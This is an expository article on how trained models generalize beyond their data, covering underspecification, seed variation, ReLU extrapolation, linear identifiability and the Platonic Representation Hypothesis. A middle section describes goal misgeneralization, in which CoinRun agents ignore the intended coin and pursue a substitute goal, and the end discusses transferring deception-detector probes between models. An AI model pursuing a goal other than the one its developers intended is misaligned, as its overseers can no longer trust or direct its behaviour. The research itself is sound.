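The largest ratio can be huge even when the change looks small. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent parts, and one value of each part becomes 1% more common. An input that combines all those values becomes $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as common, which puts the bound on the two classifiers far above 1.

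For a kind of input that $D$ never produces, the ratio is infinite. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) handles such inputs with a separate term for the worst possible error. If 5% of the new inputs are of a new kind and the ratio is at most 100 for the rest, the bound on the two classifiers rises from 10% to 15%. If all the new inputs are of a new kind, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Developers also rarely know the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

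### Language models with the same loss

A language model will continue any text, including text that could never occur in its training data. In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that the loss therefore leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Their main example is an artificial language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no "a" follows a "b".

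The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero and no correct continuation. A model can still follow the first rule by adding "bb", or it can break that rule too. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's is the same in both cases, because it gives no weight to impossible prompts.

To test this, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on the language and gave them eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule. They also trained some of the models to continue impossible prompts in a way that either kept the numbers equal or made them unequal.

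| Training | Validation loss | Completions with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With added examples that break the first rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With added examples that keep the first rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The bottom two rows show behaviour that is possible with a low loss, though nobody would train a model on such examples by accident. With ordinary training, the share of completions that kept the first rule varied less, from 34% to 63% across 20 seeds. Inductive bias therefore narrowed the range considerably but didn't determine the behaviour.

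Changing the architecture also makes a difference. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on the same language. All the models below obeyed both rules perfectly on possible prompts. The last column gives the best score during training, averaged over five seeds.

| Architecture | Test loss | First rule kept on impossible prompts |
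|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% |

The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the xLSTM is a recent revision of it. The transformer wasn't always the best at keeping a rule. The LSTM did better on two simpler languages, though there the transformer also often broke the rules on prompts that were possible in those languages. Betker's bet compares the average responses of a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text, so he could win it even if the two models treated unusual prompts quite differently.

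More data would not remove these differences. Two Bayesians with different priors can come to agree about the kind of data they keep seeing. But Mészáros and colleagues point out that for an impossible prompt, several explanations of the training data remain, and the choice between them still depends on the prior. They propose a prior that favours explanations with short programs. Consistent with this, the transformer in their experiments first learned the simpler rule, that a's come before b's, and only then learned to match the number of a's and b's.

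Arguably, almost no prompt in a natural language is strictly impossible. If every prompt has some positive probability, only one set of predictions has zero KL divergence from the truth. Reizinger and colleagues argue that models can still differ greatly on rare prompts, because training never gets the divergence to exactly zero and even a tiny divergence allows such differences. Their example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They start from a distribution for which earlier researchers proved that the best predictor has this ability. They then construct a second model that is identical to the best predictor except after prompts with $n$ worked examples, where it ranks the second-best answer just above the best one.

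The second model gets the answer wrong after every such prompt. But the probability that a training document has this form shrinks exponentially with $n$, and so does the KL divergence between the two models. If each extra example halves that probability, the divergence at $n=20$ is at most about $7\times10^{-7}$ nats. No practical test of the loss would detect a difference this small, yet users may write such prompts often.

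### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, studied models produced by ordinary training rather than constructed ones. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer.

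The copies were almost interchangeable on the standard test. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these examples the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the worst and best must have given different answers about two thirds of the time.

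The copies gave reasonably consistent results on five of the six broad categories in HANS. Most of the variation came from sentences where this word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Presumably the shortcut seldom gives the wrong answer on the training examples, so copies that rely on it and copies that use grammar score about the same. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and others that the two groups of copies lie in separate low-loss basins.

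### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Copies from such a pipeline that differ only in their random seed make different mistakes. This differs from the more familiar problem of misleading correlations in the training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier trained on such photographs does better by using the ink. Every well-trained copy would make the same mistake on unmarked skin.

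This can happen even with perfect data, for example when forecasting an epidemic from early cases. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $T$ days on average. Early infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/T$, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 per day both when $\beta=0.2$ and $T=10$ and when $\beta=0.6$ and $T=2$, so the two curves are the same at first. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and only 1.5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early cases by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $T$.

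They found similar effects in large image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both groups on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Disagreement on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
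| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Disagreement on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Part of the increase comes from the choice of objects. On ImageNet photographs of the classes that also appear in ObjectNet, disagreement was already 24.5% for ResNet-50 and 9.4% for BiT. Disagreement also rose roughly in proportion to the error rate, at about two thirds of it for ResNet-50 and about half for BiT on both tests. The networks seem to disagree more on ObjectNet mainly because the task is harder.

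On heavily pixelated photographs, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points between seeds, compared with 0.1 on the originals. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on deliberately damaged ones, so picking the seed that scored best on ordinary photographs wouldn't help.

There is also evidence that disagreement often grows predictably. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) examined many networks and many changes of distribution. Where accuracy on new data is close to a linear function of accuracy on familiar data, agreement between pairs of networks on new data is also close to a linear function of their agreement on familiar data, with nearly the same slope and intercept. This lets developers estimate accuracy in a new setting without labels from that setting. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models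 via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to large pretrained models. The 2022 paper explicitly does not claim that the pattern is universal. The BERT copies are an exception, since their standard scores were nearly identical but their scores on swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%.

### Seeds and rules in more recent language models

Later experiments show similar effects in language models trained from scratch. One task is to turn English statements into questions, such as "my unicorn does move" into "does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front. The two rules give the same answer here, but not for "the unicorn that can sing does move", where the second rule gives "can the unicorn that sing does move?"

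*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training 80 transformers per setting, each with a different seed, on questions that fit both rules. Their scores on sentences that distinguish the rules formed two clusters, so an average over seeds would describe few of the models. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that some runs settled on one rule and others kept switching between the two during training, while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed stable. In the runs that kept switching, stopping a little earlier or later could change which rule the model follows as much as a new seed would.

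*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reported a large effect in a practical system, a language model adapted to transcribe speech. The word error rates of six seeds differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice. With a decoder four times as large, the error rates of three seeds differed by up to 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

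Some tests find less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared models trained with three different seeds on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical pattern and training setup. On a score calculated from accuracy, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and 90% of gaps were at most 0.160. The largest gaps tended to occur on patterns the models had learned poorly. Three seeds are too few to find rare outliers, but the result suggests that models trained with different seeds mostly agree about grammar when the training text gives clear evidence for a rule.

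### What ReLU networks do far from their data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how ReLU networks trained by gradient descent behave outside the range of their data. They prove that for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the output at $tv$ approaches a straight line in $t$ as $t$ grows, for any direction $v$, with an error in the slope that shrinks like $1/t$. In experiments with networks of various widths and depths, the output became almost perfectly straight soon after the inputs left the range of the data.

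A ReLU network can't follow most curves beyond its training data. Suppose it learns $x^2$ from examples between $-1$ and 1. If it continues with the curve's slope of 2 at $x=1$, it predicts 19 at $x=10$ instead of 100. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic well. That network and a ReLU network could match closely between $-1$ and 1 and still differ by about 80 at $x=10$.

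If the target is linear, a ReLU network can get it right everywhere, but only if the examples cover enough directions. In $d$ dimensions, ordinary linear regression (without a constant term) needs $d$ independent examples. For very wide ReLU networks, Xu and colleagues prove that $2d$ are enough if they consist of $d$ perpendicular inputs and their negatives. In two dimensions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ will do. The negatives matter because a ReLU unit can respond on one side of zero and not on the other, so positive examples alone can't distinguish $x$ from $|x|$. (The result can be exact only without the random initial function, which otherwise leaves a different remainder for each seed.)

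A more practical version of the theorem uses random examples. Suppose the region they come from has a connected part that includes a point in every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. Then as the number of examples grows, the network's output at any input, however far away, approaches the linear target. Two such networks would therefore agree more and more closely, even far outside their data. In experiments, errors were much larger when some coordinates of the training inputs were always positive or one never changed.

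This is a rare case in which agreement on the data provably extends to the whole input space. It requires a linear target and data that vary in every direction, which real datasets often don't. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. These photographs don't determine how a classifier should label a camel in a field.

### Agents that learn a different goal

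The same ambiguity can affect the goal a system appears to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

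In training, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end, so the reward can't be used to determine which goal it has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same strategies are optimal for both in every training situation. The paper proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation, but the proof doesn't establish which goal an agent will learn.

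Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds in CoinRun, so the choice wasn't random. Separately trained agents can therefore agree on unfamiliar levels and all be wrong, presumably because they share an inductive bias towards the simpler goal. In another game, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data showed whether the colour or the shape mattered, so neither choice is an error by that data.

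The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways a general-purpose model can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to seek one object, or two different objects in succession, and tests whether their training history predicts what they will seek elsewhere. It reports that goal misgeneralisation is still difficult to predict.

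### Can broader data solve the problem?

Defenders of convergence can reply that developers should collect broader data, so that fewer situations fall outside it. The CoinRun results give this reply some support. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test.

Even a small share of some kind of input in the training distribution can help, because it makes the density ratio finite. If the share is $s$ and the new distribution consists entirely of that kind of input, the ratio is $1/s$. With an overall disagreement of 0.001 and a share of 2%, two models can differ on at most 5% of these inputs. With a share of 0.01%, the bound is 1,000%, so the models could differ on all of them. Broader data helps to the extent that each kind of input is common enough to affect the overall disagreement.

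Very large datasets contain many kinds of input that they cover poorly. Fehlauer and colleagues found that copies of a language model trained from different seeds converge more slowly and less reliably on infrequent words than on frequent ones, even though both occur in the training text. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues varied the goal's position within a region in one corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

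In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training may produce an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal if the two goals rarely differ in training. Suppose an agent's total reward, called its return, lies between 0 and 1, and only a share $\alpha$ of training levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training that only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return may stop at such an agent if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. With $\alpha=0.001$, the agent's average loss in training is at most 0.001. If 90% of the levels it meets later distinguish the goals, and it loses more than 0.5 on each of those, its average loss there exceeds 0.45.

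Ordinary tests can miss rare problems too. If a model does something dangerous on one query in a million, a test of 10,000 random queries has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion user queries would trigger it about 1,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to trigger a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, which makes it possible to forecast problems at up to 1,000 times the scale of the test. These forecasts help with rare queries from the same distribution as the test queries, but don't cover queries from a different distribution.

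Developers can search for rare situations instead of waiting for them to turn up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training against an adversary that selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the intended goal would then train mostly on levels where doing so lowers its return. They prove that if training brings the worst shortfall within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution of those levels, including distributions it never trained on. In their experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind were more robust than agents trained on a fixed distribution, but sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

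The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate, and it requires a reward that is correct even in strange cases. A game designer can place a coin anywhere, but for a language model, someone would have to produce the unfamiliar situations and decide the right behaviour in each. For cases where no situation available before deployment can distinguish the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

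## Whether equal outputs imply equal internals

The claim that models come to represent the world alike internally is stronger than the claim that they converge to the same function. For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called that layer's representation of the input. Researchers usually study these representations in one model at a time. If they find a combination of numbers in one model that shows whether a sentence is about the past, they would like to know whether other models have it too.

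Models with equal outputs can have different internals. For example, one program can compute $x^2-1$ by squaring $x$ and subtracting 1, and another by multiplying $x-1$ by $x+1$. At $x=3$ both return 8, but the intermediate result is 9 in the first program and 2 and 4 in the second, and no linear formula turns $x-1$ and $x+1$ into $x^2$ for every $x$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites a theoretical result from 2018 that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations, but this can't hold for every kind of model.

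Models can also differ in how closely their representations match, which affects what researchers can carry over from one model to another. In the table, a linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's numbers that predicts some property of the input.

| How the two representations are related | What carries over | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Same units in a different order | Everything, after matching up the units | Nothing |
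| A rotation | Linear probes (after rotating them), distances between inputs, nearest neighbours | The role of a single unit |
| Any invertible linear map | Linear probes (after applying the map) | Distances, nearest neighbours, single units |
| Same nearest neighbours only | Which inputs lie closest together | Linear probes, distances, single units |

### When identical outputs determine the last layer

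Most language models and many classifiers turn their last hidden layer into probabilities in the same way. Let $f(x)$ be the $M$ numbers in that layer for input $x$, and let $g(y)$ be a list of $M$ output weights for each label or token $y$. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two such models with the same $M$ give identical probabilities for every input, their last layers $f$ and $f'$ are related by a single invertible matrix $A$, with $f(x)=Af'(x)$ for every $x$. This property is called linear identifiability.

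The proof is short. Pick a reference label $y_0$ and divide $p(y\mid x)$ by $p(y_0\mid x)$. The sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ for $M$ labels $y$ other than $y_0$. Then $Wf(x)$ is a list of $M$ log ratios. The other model has the same log ratios, so $Wf(x)=W'f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x)=W^{-1}W'f'(x)$, and the matrix $W^{-1}W'$ is the same for every input.

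The requirement that $W$ and $W'$ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It requires at least $M+1$ labels, with output weights that differ in $M$ independent directions. Language models can meet it easily. For example, the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in its last layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But a classifier with ten labels can meet it only if its last layer has at most nine numbers. With two labels, there is only one difference between output weights, so even identical probabilities would determine only one direction in the last layer. The 50 transformers that agreed on 99.2% of elliptic curves had only two labels, so we can infer little from their agreement about whether they are alike inside.

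Where the theorem applies, if a linear probe $v\cdot f(x)$ predicts a property in one model, $(A^{\top}v)\cdot f'(x)$ gives exactly the same prediction in the other. Distances between representations can still differ. Suppose one model represents three inputs as $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4 and dividing the matching output weights by 4 gives a second model with the same output probabilities. The nearest neighbour of the first input is the second input in the original model, but the third input in the new one.

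The outputs don't determine the distances, but training may. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs linearly and then reconstruct them. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the distances between compressed inputs depend on the starting weights, however much data there is. With weight decay, every optimal solution for a given sample has the same distances. But when Shi and colleagues tested the theory on networks that don't meet its assumptions, several of its predictions failed.

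The linear identifiability theorem covers only the last hidden layer, and experiments suggest this restriction matters. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a method that finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate best. The models' last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. Because the models differ in size and don't have identical outputs, this is evidence of a similar tendency in practice but doesn't test the theorem directly. In smaller networks that matched up patches of CIFAR-10 images, the correlation rose with longer training, more data and greater width.

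### Nearly identical outputs are not enough

Two trained models almost never have exactly the same outputs, but their outputs can be close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not imply that their representations are nearly equivalent.

Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which the inputs form one cluster per label, and each cluster lies closest to the output weights for its own label. The clusters are arranged differently in the two models, so "truck" might lie between "car" and "ship" in one and between "car" and "horse" in the other. They then made all the output weights longer without moving the clusters. This makes both models more certain of the same labels, so their probabilities converge, but their representations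 stay as different as before. As the length of the output weights rose from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between their representations, after choosing the best linear combinations, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

The proof of linear identifiability uses the log ratios for many labels, including very improbable ones, but KL divergence gives those labels almost no weight. If one model gives "truck" a probability of $10^{-6}$ for a picture of a cat and another gives it $10^{-12}$, this adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence, even though their log probabilities for it differ by almost 14.

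If each input has only one label in the data, two classifiers can both have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different last layers. So while a small excess loss guarantees that two models make similar predictions, it does not guarantee that their representations are similar.

Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between output distributions that does control the representations. Let $s_p(y)$ be the standard deviation, across inputs, of $\ln p(y\mid x)-\ln p(y_0\mid x)$. The main part of the distance looks for the label with the largest value of

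$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\ln p(y\mid x)}{s_p(y)}-\frac{\ln p'(y\mid x)}{s_{p'}(y)}\right]}.$$

A similar term exchanges the roles of inputs and labels. Improbable labels count as much as probable ones. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions in the last layer. The bound is therefore informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is about 0.00065 when $M = 768$. Language models trained from different seeds are unlikely to be that close.

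To see whether training produces such rearrangements, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two numbers in the last layer. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This shows that equally good networks can arrange their clusters differently. The result is weaker evidence about networks with nearly identical outputs, because these two had a large KL divergence of about 1.1. A last layer of two numbers also leaves much less room than usual for arranging the clusters.

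In another experiment, 20 networks at each of several widths were trained to classify points in a plane. Wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations, and varied less from seed to seed. So the inductive bias of larger networks may produce similarity that the loss alone doesn't guarantee.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* makes the much broader claim that networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, pictures and text are the shadows, and models that learn from either should come to represent the same underlying world.

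The paper mainly measures how much nearest neighbours overlap between models. For each captioned picture, researchers find the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to it and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the share of these neighbours that match, averaged over all the pairs. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 test tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models.

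The paper proposes three causes:

- **More tasks.** Each extra task or example rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit them all.
- **More capacity.** If there is an optimal representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it, and so to find the same one.
- **A bias towards simplicity.** Networks tend to find a simple representation that fits the data. As Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception of Reality* explains, this should lead bigger models towards a smaller set of solutions.

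These arguments resemble those for convergence to one function, but the argument from capacity also assumes that a single representation is best. In the models that Roeder and colleagues studied, the loss depends only on the outputs, so applying any invertible linear map to the last layer leaves the loss unchanged if the output weights are adjusted to match. Something else, such as weight decay, would have to favour one of these representations. Convergence is also limited because different senses capture different information, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges. For example, a description of how an object feels can convey its shape but not its colour.

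### Neighbours without distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' complete tables of similarities between inputs. Even unrelated representations have a CKA above zero, and it rises with their effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. According to a formula that Shi and colleagues give, two unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs have an average CKA of about 0.10 when each has an effective dimension of 100, and 0.29 when each has 300. Wider models can therefore look more alike by chance. Deeper models can too, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score.

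To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the highest score each time. They chose a high score from these shuffles as a threshold, then rescaled the original scores so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match still scored 1. With a threshold of 0.30, an original score of 0.40 becomes $0.10/0.70\approx0.14$.

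They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance is only about 1% at any model width. Models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the work took place, Gröger says that the remaining global differences matter for AI alignment.

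Shi and colleagues show how two models could give inputs the same nearest neighbours but different distances. They analysed an idealised case in which two models learn the same relation between inputs with different training objectives. With enough data, a squared distance $D$ in one model becomes $2(1-e^{-D/(2t)})$ in the other, where $t$ is a constant. At $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.90. The order of the distances stays the same, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbours.

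Three other studies from 2026 dispute how local the agreement is:

- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. When they searched 15 million picture–caption pairs instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% each time.
- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models shared more links, which suggests that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but it weakened as the test required the lengths of the links to match too.
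- Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links simply joined an input to its nearest neighbour. They also found that correcting the highest score across layers can itself reverse a trend. For one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 in CKA into −0.85. At fixed layers the upward trend survived, so they consider global convergence an open question.

The evidence that models share broad categories is therefore stronger than the evidence that they organize concepts the same way in detail. If a language model groups animals together, a vision model probably does too, but the two won't necessarily arrange the animals within that group the same way.

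Models that take the same kind of input are much more alike. On the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models ordered the distances between descriptions of pictures in the same category, and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Findings about how one language model arranges ordinary inputs therefore have a good chance of applying to another. But these scores don't show that the models use the same units or steps to produce their answers.

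### Convergence under similar pressures

A related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, holds that the world itself has simple summaries that many different learners will discover. The standard example is temperature, which summarises the motion of many gas molecules in one number. *An Ontology of Representations*, a LessWrong post, discusses the natural abstraction hypothesis alongside the Platonic hypothesis.

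Some people on the forum favour a weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, called the convergent abstraction hypothesis. It holds that learners arrive at the same abstractions when they have similar data, pressures and limits. By analogy, sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both needed to swim fast, while squid, which hunt in the same sea but have no backbone, look quite different. Two networks might likewise share an abstraction only because both have to compress the same kind of data with similar architectures. Finding similar representations in similar models can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because both predict it.

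Image classifiers mostly label ordinary photographs as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, people could understand the changes needed to fool them. For instance, when an image of a cloud was altered so that a classifier would label it a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white became snow. The more human-like abstraction depended on training with several resolutions, as well as on the photographs.

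Supporters of the weaker hypothesis worry that the same could be true of moral concepts. A language model's idea of "good" might match people's on ordinary examples but differ from theirs when a system optimises hard for the model's idea.

This also limits how far findings about one model's internals apply to another. In the proof by Roeder and colleagues, the linear map holds at exactly those inputs where the two models' probabilities are equal. A researcher can fit such a map on ordinary text and use it to transfer a probe, such as a deception detector, to another model. Success on ordinary text wouldn't show that the probe works on unusual prompts, where the models are most likely to differ, so the researcher would have to test it on those separately.
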